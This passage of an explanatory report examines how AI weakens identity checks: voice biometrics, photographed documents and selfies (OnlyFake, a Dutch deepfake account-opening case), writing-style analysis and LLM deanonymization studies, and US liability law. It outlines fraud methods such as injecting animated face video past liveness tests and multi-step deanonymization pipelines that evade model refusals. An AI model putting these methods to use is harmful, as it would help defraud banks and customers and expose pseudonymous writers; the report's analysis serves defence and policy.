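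Then Microsoft changed direction. *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026), a notice to customers dated 12 August, announced voice biometrics for its call-centre product, with general availability due on 15 September. Customers can combine the voice check with one-time passwords and security questions, but the passwords are optional. Microsoft had also launched a voice generator, MAI-Voice-1, in April, as Biometric Update reported in *Voice AI expands attack surface for speaker biometrics as APIs proliferate*. The company now both develops synthetic speech and sells the check that synthetic speech weakens, which will complicate any attempt to divide responsibility between developers and vendors.

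### Is voice still useful as one layer?

Vendors and banks mostly defend voice as one check among several. The arithmetic partly supports this defense. If a clone passes the voice check half the time, and an attacker can supply the customer's one-time code in 2% of cases, then 0.5 × 0.02 = 1% of attempts pass both checks.

That calculation assumes the two failures are unrelated. A thief holding the customer's unlocked phone has the registered number and can read the codes, so only the voice check can stop him. It does so half the time, which is still worth something. Smallman suggested that phone companies share data that authenticates the calling device, and he called their failure to do so the "real missed opportunity". This would help against a cloned voice played from another phone, but not against a thief using the customer's own.

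The case for voice also depends on what the bank would use instead. In 2023 Lloyds said Voice ID was more secure than "traditional knowledge-based authentication methods", and Halifax, which belongs to the same group, told Vahl nearly the same thing. They are probably right. Criminals can buy or look up a date of birth or a mother's maiden name, and a bank that went back to security questions might well lose more money. But security questions are a low standard, and beating them doesn't show that voice is better than a security key or a confirmation in the bank's app.

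Some organisations still treat voice as more than a supplement to other checks. In June 2025 Biometric Update reported that Metro Credit Union in Massachusetts was adopting a system that would let its nearly 200,000 members reach their accounts "with just their voice". In Britain, HSBC's first direct was still relying on Voice ID in a case that the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against financial firms, decided in early 2026. A customer had failed the check and blamed his regional accent. The ombudsman thought a poor phone line might explain the failure, noted that the customer had turned down other ways to verify himself, and rejected the complaint.

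The case did not involve a cloned voice, and the outcome may well have been fair. But one of the ombudsman's reasons for finding the bank's reliance on Voice ID reasonable was that it "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN", even though HSBC's own system had accepted an imitation nearly nine years earlier.

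## Can a photographed document or a selfie still prove identity?

Voice checks work only for existing customers, because a new customer has no voiceprint on file. To open an account online, which the industry calls remote onboarding, a bank has to start from a government-issued document, usually a passport, driving licence or identity card.

### From photograph to account

ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank, began letting people sign up by phone in 2015. Applicants sent a selfie, a photograph of their identity card or passport, and a payment of one euro cent, according to Biometric Update's *ABN Amro banking customers can confirm ID with a selfie*. Many banks now use a longer procedure.

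After the applicant photographs the document, software identifies its type, reads the printed details and tests whether they agree. The coded lines at the bottom of a passport repeat the holder's name, date of birth and document number, and include check digits that the issuer calculates from the other characters. These tests catch misread letters and careless forgeries, but the formula for the check digits is public, so a careful forger can get them right without AI.

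The applicant then takes a selfie, which software compares with the portrait on the document. A liveness test may require the applicant to turn their head, or may only analyze the light and texture in a short video. Finally, the bank can look up the details in a database. The most useful one is the issuer's record of which documents exist and which ones their holders have reported lost.

Most recent passports also contain a chip that a phone can read when held against the passport. The chip stores the holder's details and photograph, along with a digital signature made with the issuing government's secret key. Altering one letter or one pixel makes the signature invalid, and a forger with an image generator can't produce a valid one without the key. Digital identity wallets apply the same idea to credentials stored on a phone.

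How much AI helps a criminal depends on which part of the application is false. He can invent a document with his own photograph on it and submit a genuine selfie, or he can use a picture of somebody else's real document and fake the face in the selfie.

| Step | Does AI weaken it? | Can it catch an invented document with the criminal's own face? | Can it catch a copy of a real document with a faked face? |
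| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspecting the document photograph | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes, if software notices that it is a copy |
| Consistency tests | Slightly | Sometimes | No |
| Selfie match | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Liveness test | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Issuer's record | No | Yes | Only if the holder has reported the document |
| Signed chip | No | Yes | Yes |

The chip does well in both columns because a picture of a passport does not include the chip. But a thief who has the passport itself can present a valid chip, so the face check is the only defence left. Banks also can't insist on a chip from everyone, since most American driving licences don't have one.

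### A fake passport for $15

Yuriy Nazarenko used to forge identity documents by hand in his grandfather's flat in Ukraine. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) describes how he edited passport scans pixel by pixel, sometimes for more than twelve hours at a sitting, and spent up to a week on one good fake. He then made templates, built a website that filled them in automatically, and added generative AI when it became widely available. The site, OnlyFake, sold fakes for $15 each.

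The site offered customers driving licences for all fifty US states and passports for the United States and about 56 other countries, in packages of up to 1,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Creator Of "OnlyFake" Charged And Pleads Guilty*. The images could look like scans or like snapshots of a card lying on a table. The snapshots were probably more useful, since a bank is likely to treat one as a sign that the applicant has the physical document.

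If fake documents cost $15 each and one in ten is accepted, a criminal spends $150 on documents per account. At the same success rate, handmade forgeries of Nazarenko's standard could take ten weeks of skilled work per account.

Prosecutors say the site produced at least about 10,000 documents between 2021 and 2024. The true number may be much higher. Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds from the site, which would equal 80,000 documents at $15 each, or more with the bulk discounts. But customers paid in cryptocurrency, so a rise in its value may explain some of the difference. Neither number measures how many of the fakes got past a bank. Cox reports that the users included North Koreans seeking IT jobs under false identities, and that other sites copied OnlyFake.

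Nazarenko pleaded guilty in February 2026 to conspiring to commit identity-document fraud, which carries up to 15 years in prison. Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* reports that the judge later decided the year he had already spent in jail was enough.

It is hard to say how much of the harm from OnlyFake was due to AI, though press coverage usually calls it an AI service. Nazarenko said he had automated the work before he added generative AI, and prosecutors did not mention AI in their announcement. A program that pastes a name and a photograph into a template can do a lot of damage without AI. AI probably helped most by varying the images, for example by showing different tables across a thousand snapshots.

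This also limits what the developer of a general image generator could have achieved by refusing requests for passports, much as some photocopiers block copies of banknotes. Refusals are worth having because they stop casual users, but they would not have stopped Nazarenko, who already had his templates, and they do not bind someone running an open-weight model on their own computer.

### Deceiving the camera, or bypassing it

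A criminal who uses someone else's document has to get past the face check. In a presentation attack, he shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photo, a face on a screen or a mask. In an injection attack, he bypasses the camera and submits a file or a video stream instead. iProov (2026), a company that sells liveness tests, calls injection the most pressing type of attack and the easiest to scale.

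That is a vendor's opinion, but there are good reasons to believe it. A printed photo or a screen leaves traces that software can look for, such as glare, flat surfaces and the pattern of the screen's pixels. An injected video has none of these. It is also easier to repeat, because a program can submit a file many times without anyone in front of a phone. Defending against it requires checking where the video came from as well as how it looks.

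Asking someone to turn their head was a good liveness test when criminals had only still photographs. AI software can now animate a face from a photograph so that it turns on request. If a criminal injects that video directly into the verification system instead of showing it to a camera, a test designed to detect paper and screens may fail because neither is present.

### Forty-seven accounts at ABN AMRO

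In the Dutch case, a man collected pictures of other people's identity papers, some from social media and some by advertising a flat in Amsterdam and asking interested people to send a copy for "verification". He then used doctored selfies to apply for accounts at ABN AMRO in their names. DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reported these details from the court hearing in March. The bank's system accepted the images as correct because of their biometric features, according to Amsterdams Dagblad's *2,5 jaar cel voor oplichten bank met deepfake-technologie* (2026).

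The man opened accounts this way for months. Criminals used them for bank-helpdesk fraud, among other things, as De Stentor's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto's van slachtoffers* (2026) reported. In this kind of fraud, a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank and persuades the victim to move money, which the criminals can receive in an account under a stranger's name. ABN AMRO's identity check therefore also protected people who had never dealt with the bank.

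The bank uncovered the scheme by investigating an application that combined a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man, a mistake that a person would have spotted at once.

The man denied knowing about the deepfakes. He told the court that he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that somebody else had taken over his computer remotely and produced the images. But investigators had found several of the photographs and documents on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts. In June the Amsterdam court sentenced him to 30 months, six of them suspended. By then the number of accounts had risen from 46 to 47. The court also ordered him to pay the bank just over €13,000, or about €280 per account, according to Privacy Nieuws' *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for €6,240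 in March.

He may not have worked alone. Omroep Flevoland's *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank* reports that a second suspect was arrested in October 2026 and that a co-suspect had been sentenced to two and a half years in June. The broadcaster does not name the bank, but this looks like the same case. If it is, the bank went to the police in May 2025.

iProov points out that it is not public whether the man uploaded his selfies or injected them. The company argues that either way, a face match cannot tell a synthetic face from a real one, and that liveness tests exist to fill this gap. iProov sells liveness tests, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but cloned voices exploit the same weakness in voiceprint matching.

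NIST recommends that systems accept no more than 7% of fakes shown to a sensor. At that rate, he would have needed about 670 attempts on average to open 47 accounts, and a bank ought to notice that many doctored selfies. The system therefore probably accepted far more than 7% of his fakes. The comparison is rough because NIST's limit does not cover injected images.

Checking the issuer's record probably would not have helped, because the names and numbers belonged to real people with real documents. Reading the chip would have helped, at least for the victims who had only sent a picture. Dutch passports and identity cards have chips, so this was a practical option for most applicants, although it would have shut out anyone whose phone could not read them.

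The victims could hardly have protected themselves. Landlords and employers regularly ask for a copy of an identity document, and once someone has sent one, they cannot get it back. ABN AMRO's *One in four Dutch people think they have nothing worth taking* reports that 39% of people in the Netherlands store a copy of their identity document online. Most of those copies are presumably in private email or cloud storage, but criminals could use any copy exposed in a data breach.

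The bank had more warning than its customers. In April 2024 a Dutch member of parliament asked the finance minister about a report that hackers were copying people's faces and stealing money from their bank accounts. The minister replied in May that the incident had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën* (2024). That was true, but it stopped being reassuring about a year later.

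### Official warnings and slow standards

In November 2024 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, issued an alert to American banks about deepfakes. Since 2023 banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes, including altered or AI-generated identity documents. The alert listed signs to look for, such as a photograph that does not fit the customer's stated age, or a customer who uses third-party webcam software during a live check. It created no new duty to buy better checks, but a US bank can no longer call this kind of fraud unforeseeable.

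Technical standards took longer to update. NIST publishes its rules for proving identity at enrolment separately from its rules for signing in. Temoshok and colleagues published the first draft of the new enrolment rules, SP 800-63A-4, in December 2022 and the final version on 31 July 2025. The previous edition, dated March 2020, was in force the whole time OnlyFake was selling fakes.

The Kantara Initiative certifies identity services against NIST's guidelines, including the new requirements on injection attacks and forged media. It published its criteria for the enrolment volume in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. Services certified under the old edition keep their certificates and can wait until their next three-yearly assessment to switch. A service that passed in early 2026 could therefore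 hold a valid certificate until early 2029 without having its injection detection assessed. A relying party can check by asking which edition the certificate refers to.

### Does the EU AI Act leave a gap?

Jakimenko (2026), in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, argues that the European Union's AI Act has a "gaping hole where rules about identity verification ought to be". She founded the deepfake detection company Cyberette (Disrupts, *Fintech built its front door around a face*). A requirement for banks to detect deepfakes would be good for her business, but her claim is still worth checking against the law.

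She is largely right about the AI Act itself. Its rules on deepfakes concern disclosure. Companies that provide image generators must mark the output as artificial in a form software can read, and people who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is fake. A fraudster will not disclose this, and he can choose a tool that adds no mark. The Act also does not require a bank to look for the mark.

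The Act's list of high-risk systems, which must meet standards of accuracy and robustness, also leaves out biometric verification, meaning AI whose only purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. Legislators deliberately excluded it because they were worried about systems that pick strangers out of a crowd and thought that a one-to-one comparison had only a minor effect on people's rights. They were considering the person in front of the camera and gave little weight to the person whose name a fraudster is using.

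Besides the AI Act, European banks are subject to anti-money-laundering rules, which already require them to verify new customers. In 2022 the European Banking Authority issued guidelines on remote onboarding, which have applied since October 2023, well before the accounts at ABN AMRO. Where no employee takes part in the check, the guidelines require banks to run a liveness test and to make sure that the applicant takes the photograph or video during the session. The gap is therefore narrower than Jakimenko suggests, but the guidelines set no maximum for the share of fakes a test may accept, and the AI Act does not require the vendor to prove that its product can stop a deepfake.

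A bank could close much of this gap by contractually requiring vendors to have their injection detection certified against a European specification, CEN/TS 18099. Biometric Update mentions one vendor, Identomat, that has already earned a certificate at the "High" level.

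## Can writing style still show who wrote something?

Stylometry works on whatever a person has already written, so it doesn't require them to enrol first, as a bank's voiceprint check does. An investigator can use it after the writer has died, and anyone can use it without the writer's knowledge.

In 2012 Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie while they were travelling round the world, then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she used a lot of semicolons, so he used them too. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes how forensic linguists detected the imitation, because Debbie used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose than he did.

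Courts and police are the best-known users of evidence from writing style. University examiners use it too, and editors sometimes need to know whether a contributor wrote a submission. Some email filters compare messages sent in a chief executive's name with the executive's real messages, to catch impostors asking for payment.

### From word counts to a distance

Suppose a company receives an anonymous letter and suspects two employees, Anna and Ben. An analyst counts a few habits in the letter and in each employee's old emails. The last column shows how much each habit typically varies from one writer to another.

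| Habit | Letter | Anna | Ben | Typical variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "of" per 1,000 words | 24 | 27 | 33 | 6 |
| "but" per 1,000 words | 8 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Words per sentence | 14 | 15 | 21 | 4 |
| The characters "n't" per 1,000 words | 14 | 11 | 5 | 4 |

The analyst divides each difference by the typical variation and averages the results. The letter's average is 0.5 when compared with Anna's writing and about 1.9 when compared with Ben's. John Burrows's Delta method, published in 2002, applies this calculation to a long list of common words. Small words are useful because people need them whatever the topic.

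A distance of 0.5 makes Anna the better candidate of the two, but somebody else may have written the letter. The analyst also needs to know how far apart two texts by one person usually are. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) measured this on Amazon reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 people, using LUAR, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. A cutoff of about 0.26 separated the two groups best, though they overlapped. A same-author pair was closer than a different-author pair about 96% of the time.

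Forensic scientists prefer to report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the suspect wrote the text than if someone else did.

### Imitations fool friends more often than software

Zeng and Nini tested whether a chatbot could do better than Starbuck. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, samples of a person's writing and asked it to rewrite somebody else's text in that style. The samples came from 76 email writers, 46 people who texted or chatted online, and 60 Twitter users. Six authorship-verification programs rejected most of the imitations. Elaborate instructions did not consistently work better than one-sentence instructions.

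Some programs rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected real texts by other people. On emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69% higher for imitations. For that to be possible, LUAR must have correctly rejected fewer than 60% of the real texts by other people, so the increase partly reflects its poor performance on those texts. Zeng and Nini attribute the difference to GPT-4o varying its vocabulary more than people do, since people tend to repeat themselves.

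Gupta and Ishihara tested six newer models, all available by January 2026. Each model read three reviews by one person, then imitated that person in a review of a different kind of product. The test covered 100 reviewers. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations met the threshold for same authorship 32.5% of the time. The rate was 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast and zero for the other three.

Gemini did well largely by copying. With the simpler prompt, 743 of its sentences exactly matched sentences in the samples, compared with 58 exact matches between different reviews by the same person. It copied almost as much when the prompt told it not to. Copying would still fool a program that measures only distance, but an examiner who has the originals could find the copied sentences with a text search. The 100 reviewers were the most consistent in the collection, and consistent writers were easier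 to imitate, so the success rates would probably be lower for most people.

People who know the supposed writer are easier to fool. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had participants chat without knowing whether they were talking to a person or an imitation. Participants mistook the best prompted imitations for the real person 25% of the time. The rate rose to 44% when the researchers further trained a small open-weight model on the person's own messages and gave it a memory of facts about the person. According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the participants were acquaintances of the people being imitated, and how often they texted each other was one of the best predictors of whether a participant would notice the imitation.

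The 25% and the 0–3% come from different tests, and a friend in a chat also judges what the other side knows. But the gap fits the difference in method. A friend looks for familiar phrases and shared memories, while software counts habits that neither the friend nor the forger notices. So a court with a good analyst is better placed than an accounts clerk who thinks an email "sounds like" the boss. Forgers may also do best with email. Zeng and Nini's programs had the lowest confidence when rejecting emails, and Gupta and Ishihara report that *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found models better at imitating emails and news articles than blogs and forum posts.

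Style is still not safe from a determined attacker. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study in which Alperin and colleagues used open models and more strategic attacks to get up to 78% of impersonations past verification software. Newer models may not need writing samples. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and the name of a forum, and asked it for two comments in that user's style. When shown these comments, the same model named the intended user from at least one of them for 88 of 565 accounts. Because the same model wrote and judged the comments, the result is little evidence of how other judges would do, but it suggests that failure rates from early 2026 are a poor guide to 2027.

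### A mismatch now proves less

Writing with AI weakens stylometry, even though most people who do it aren't trying to impersonate anyone. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), a model drafted texts such as apology letters from participants' bullet points. Drafts from one participant's bullet points were no more alike in style than drafts from different participants' bullet points, so a person who sends such a draft unedited sends a message that lacks their own style.

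When a suspect uses AI to draft some of her messages, a mismatch in style loses more of its value as evidence than a match does. Suppose a test reports a match for 90% of same-author pairs and 10% of different-author pairs. A match is then nine times as likely if she wrote the text, and a mismatch is nine times as likely if she didn't. Now suppose AI drafts 40% of her genuine messages, and these match her old writing only 10% of the time. A match is then 5.8 times as likely if she wrote the text, but a mismatch is only about 2.1 times as likely if she didn't.

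An email filter that checks writing style would therefore stop many real messages from the chief executive. A student whose essay doesn't resemble her earlier work may have used a chatbot, perhaps with permission, rather than paid someone to write it. People who want to hide their identity can also use a model to disguise their style on purpose. *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (2025) found that models tend to be better at concealing a style than at copying one.

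An examiner can first check whether AI wrote the text. Desai and colleagues found that Pangram, a commercial detector whose maker employs one of the researchers, caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also caught 97% and flagged one human text. In May 2026, people mocked the literary magazine Granta for asking Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story. Desai and colleagues conclude that this approach would have been reasonable a few months later. But an examiner cannot use a detector to identify who typed the instructions.

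### Naming an anonymous writer

A working authorship test is a danger to someone who writes under a pseudonym. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving three chatbots a passage about a pupil's schoolwork. ChatGPT and Gemini guessed the wrong writers, but Claude correctly named her.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this kind of identification on 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then tried to find each person's account among about 89,000. A language model summarised what each account revealed, such as jobs, cities and interests. A search program picked the 100 accounts most similar to each profile, a second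 model chose one or none, and a third estimated how likely the match was to be correct.

The system found 45.1% of the people when the threshold was set so that 99% of its answers were right. An older method that compared lists of attributes, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%. In a harder test, the system had to link Reddit users across different film forums using only their opinions of films. It found 2.8% of them at the same precision.

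The Hacker News figure has two weaknesses. First, Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to find than people who are hiding. Second, everyone in the test had an account in the pool. If the system names 451 of 1,000 people correctly and five wrongly, it is 99% precise. If the test also included 9,000 people with no account in the pool, and the system wrongly named 1% of them, precision would fall to about 83%. An attacker can reduce these errors by setting a stricter threshold for a match. In a separate Reddit test, the researchers estimated that their method would still find about 9% of users at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match.

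That system relied mainly on what people said and hardly at all on how they said it. Desai and colleagues used a simpler method in which style can matter more. They gave a model one text, without web access or a list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Their largest collection was 15,136 reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews, so no model could have memorised the answers. One of the researchers had helped to run the conference, and only he had access to the reviews.

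Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55.5% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 48.8%, Gemini 4 Argon 37.7%, GPT-6.1 Sol 22.3% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.4%. When the researchers added the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, Fable 5.2's score on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose to 76.1%. A random pick from the list would almost never be right. The highest possible score was 84.1%, because some reviewers had opted out of being listed.

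To test how much of this depends on style, the researchers had another model reword the texts while keeping their meaning. On a smaller set of private reviews by six people, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%, so wording mattered a lot there. On research papers it fell only from 35% to 31%, presumably because the model identified authors mainly from the subject and citations.

The people most at risk have written a lot online. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of those by users with none. Its confidence also helped predict whether it was right. On recent public texts, the answers it gave with at least 25% confidence were right 87% of the time. That is accurate enough for a stalker, but about one in eight of those answers named someone who did not write the text.

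### Who answers for a loss of anonymity?

When a forged email gets past a filter, there is a company that chose the filter and a vendor that sold it. A pseudonymous writer has no such company or vendor, and was protected by the hours an investigator needed to find her. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues had AI agents search the web for the people behind 338 lightly disguised Hacker News profiles. The agents correctly identified 67% of them at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name. As with a CAPTCHA, the protection depends on how much it costs to defeat, but here a person's safety is at stake. The writer is safe only while finding her name costs more than it is worth to anyone.

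An anonymous writer never chose to rely on her style being hard to identify, so she can't replace that protection with a better one, and no contract makes anyone liable if it fails. A bank can switch off its voice check at any time, but the ICML reviewers can't take back what they wrote in 2020, and anything they have published since makes those reviews easier to attribute. Deleting posts does not remove them from a model that has already learned from them. A credential that proves she is a person without revealing her name would not help either if her writing identifies her.

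The harm is also hard to measure or prove. A reviewer whose grant application fails may never learn that an author she once rejected was on the panel, or that he had asked a chatbot about her review. Even if she suspected it, he could say he had guessed from the topic, and sometimes that would be true. Academic anonymity was never very strong. Desai and colleagues cite a 2003 study that matched 40–45% of papers to their authors using citations alone.

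A conference that promises reviewers anonymity comes closest to being a relying party, because it uses that promise to invite candid reviews. Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, notes that the reviewers who sign their names now are mostly senior and secure, and he doubts that academics will be content to trust curious authors not to try to identify them. A conference could offer to reword reviews before releasing them, but many reviewers would still be identifiable, so it should warn them of that risk if it continues to promise anonymity.

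Platforms control how easily outsiders can copy posts in bulk. In October 2026 Reddit said it would require people to log in before reading, and its chief executive gave unauthorised scraping as a key reason, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). A login requirement does not affect posts that developers have already used for training. American courts have repeatedly upheld a constitutional right to anonymity, as Columbia Journalism Review's *why ending anonymity would not make social media better* reports, but that right restrains the government and does not stop a private person from asking a chatbot who wrote a post.

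Developers can make their models refuse to identify who wrote a text. Lermen and colleagues doubt this would stop their method, because it breaks the job into summarising, searching and ranking, each of which looks harmless. The single-text method is easier to block because the user has to ask outright who wrote something. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 through the interface Anthropic sells to software developers. Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing. Refusals would also hinder historians and forensic linguists with good reasons to ask, and would protect anonymous writers only until an open-weight model gets much better than 5.4%.

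## Who pays today when a check fails?

A bank customer who loses money can usually claim compensation from someone, unlike a writer who loses her anonymity. Payment law divides most losses between the customer and her bank, the relying party, depending mainly on whether she authorised the payment.

In most countries, who pays for a voice-cloning fraud depends on whether the criminal fooled the bank or the customer. Suppose Ruth has $20,000 in her account. If a criminal clones her voice, calls her bank and persuades a clerk to reset her password so that he can move the money himself, the bank bears the loss. If he clones her son's voice instead, calls Ruth and begs her to send $20,000 for a lawyer, she bears it, even though the software and the sum are the same.

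The traditional reason is that a bank owes its customer a debt, which it can reduce only on her instructions. If Ruth gave no instructions, the bank has paid out its own money, but if she did, it has done what she asked.

### When the clone fools an American bank

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, is the main protection for American consumers. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone else started it without the consumer's authority and she got no benefit from it. A customer who loses a card or code and reports it within two business days of finding out owes at most $50. If she waits longer, she may owe up to $500, and if she ignores a statement for more than 60 days, she can lose everything a thief takes after that. The bank can't make her pay more for being careless.

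The bank also has to prove that Ruth authorised a disputed transfer. This partly answers Vladimiro Sassone's 2017 question of how a victim could prove that a mimic had made the call. But the rule won't help her much if the bank has a recording that matches her voiceprint and nobody suspects a clone.

The Act does not cover a one-off transfer that a customer arranges with a bank employee by phone. In *Kashanchi v. Texas Commerce Medical Bank* (1983), a federal appeals court applied this exclusion to a $4,900 transfer even though the customer denied making the call. So if the criminal asks the clerk to send Ruth's money, Regulation E probably doesn't protect her. If he gets only a new password from the clerk and sends the money through the bank's website, the regulation probably does protect her, unless he sends it by wire, which the Act also excludes.

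### New York v. Citibank

Wire transfers, which banks send each other over networks such as Fedwire, are also outside the Act. Courts and regulators have historically treated consumers' wires as outside Regulation E too, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026). New York's attorney general, Letitia James, is challenging that reading in a suit against Citibank over money that thieves wired out of customers' accounts. She argues that, for an online wire, the exclusion covers the payment from bank to bank but not the bank's earlier debit from the consumer's account.

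In January 2025, the trial judge, J. Paul Oetken, accepted enough of this theory in *Opinion and Order* to let the claim proceed. That September, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, agreed to hear Citibank's appeal before any trial, according to Orrick's *Second Circuit to review whether EFTA covers online wire transfers* (2025). Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies* (2025) lists the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute among the groups supporting the bank.

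*Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (Perera, 2026) reports that the judges seemed responsive to Citibank's argument at the hearing on 6 April 2026. The court had not ruled by 4 May. Questions at a hearing are a weak guide to the result, but a consumer in New York should not count on Regulation E covering a wire.

If Citibank wins, Ruth could still get her $20,000 back. Her claim would fall under the rules that already govern business customers, and her bank would have more ways to defend itself.

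### When the money belongs to a business

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states have adopted, starts from the same place as Regulation E. A bank that pays out on an order its customer didn't authorise must refund her. But the bank can move the loss to the customer if

- the two had agreed on a security procedure for checking payment orders,
- the procedure was "commercially reasonable", and
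- the bank proves that it followed the procedure and accepted the order in good faith.

A judge, not a jury, decides what is commercially reasonable. The judge considers what the customer asked for, what the bank knew about her usual payments, what alternatives it offered her, and what similar banks and customers generally use.

In May 2009, criminals used an employee's online banking details to make six payments, totalling about $589,000, from the account of Patco, a construction company in Maine. The bank blocked or recovered some of the money, but Patco still lost about $345,000. The bank's software had given the first fraudulent payment a risk score of 790, far above the 10 to 214 that Patco's payments usually scored, but nobody at the bank acted on the score or phoned Patco. The bank had also lowered the amount that triggered security questions from $100,000 to $1, so customers typed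 their answers for practically every payment, which gave password-stealing software many more chances to record them. In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit held that the bank's security procedure as a whole was not commercially reasonable.

In March 2010, criminals stole $440,000 from Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that handled money for property sales, and sent it to Cyprus. Its bank, BancorpSouth, had offered "dual control", which requires a second employee with a separate password to approve each payment. Choice had declined twice, partly because it often had only one suitable person in the office. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), the Eighth Circuit ruled for the bank, so Choice bore the loss.

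Together, the two cases give banks good reason to offer stronger checks and to get any refusal in writing. If Ruth runs a small roofing company and declines dual control because she does the books alone, her company may well bear the $20,000 loss. Regulation E wouldn't help, because it protects only accounts held for personal or household purposes.

### Is a voiceprint still commercially reasonable?

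Both cases were about passwords, so applying them to a voiceprint involves some guesswork. Article 4A doesn't rule voiceprints out, and its 2022 amendments, which many states have adopted, list biometrics among the things a security procedure may use. But Article 4A has always provided that comparing a signature with a specimen is not by itself a security procedure, and a court might find comparing a voice with a stored recording similar.

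A bank would point out that Microsoft began selling a new voice check in September 2026 and that other banks still use them, since the law counts general use in the bank's favour. A customer would point to the reporters who got into their own accounts, OpenAI's call in 2024 to phase out voice authentication, and NIST's ban on voice comparison in federal systems. In *Patco*, the judges gave weight to the bank's knowledge of password-stealing software and to the way it set up its security questions, which made the problem worse. On similar reasoning, a bank that lets a voice match alone release $20,000 in 2026 would probably lose, but it would probably win if it also required confirmation in its app or rang the customer back on a number it already held.

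*Patco* also makes it risky for a bank to buy a clone detector and then let its staff ignore the warnings. If a flagged call turns out to be a clone, the bank's records will show that it was warned.

Even if the procedure was reasonable, the customer can also recover the money by proving that the criminal didn't get the information he needed from her staff or from a source she controlled. The drafters of this rule in Article 4A were thinking of passwords and access devices, but with a cloned voice, the information may be a recording. Ruth's company has a decent argument if the criminal took the recording from a radio interview. If he took it from an advertisement on the company's own website, the bank could argue that she controlled the source. The rule applies whether or not the customer was at fault, so the company could lose $20,000 because its owner appeared in that advertisement.

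### When the clone fools the customer

If Ruth sends the money herself because she believes her son is in trouble, Regulation E doesn't require her bank to refund it. The transfer counts as authorised because she started it, even though she was tricked. Article 4A leads to the same result for her company.

Suppose instead that the caller asks Ruth to read out the code on her phone, then uses it to send the money himself. The official commentary on Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if the thief obtained the means of access by fraud, so now the bank pays. Ruth made much the same mistake in both calls, but she loses the $20,000 only when she sends it herself.

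Italian businessman Massimo Moratti transferred nearly €1 million in 2025 after fraudsters used AI to mimic a minister's voice. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that the money was later recovered.

American scam victims sometimes sue their banks, arguing that the bank should have noticed the scam, with mixed results. *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?* (Place, 2026) describes a 76-year-old PNC customer who lost $390,000 to a scam involving gold coins and a fake antivirus bill. PNC says it had no obligation to step in, but a state judge has let the suit go forward. A federal judge dismissed a similar claim against Citibank by a man who had lost nearly $4 million from family trusts, according to Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit*.

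New York is also suing the company that runs Zelle, a payment network owned by large banks, accusing it of enabling more than $1 billion in scams. *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit* (Pape, 2026) reports that a judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026. That is an early step, and neither PNC nor Zelle's operator has lost at trial, so Ruth still can't rely on getting a refund.

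### Four other ways to divide the loss

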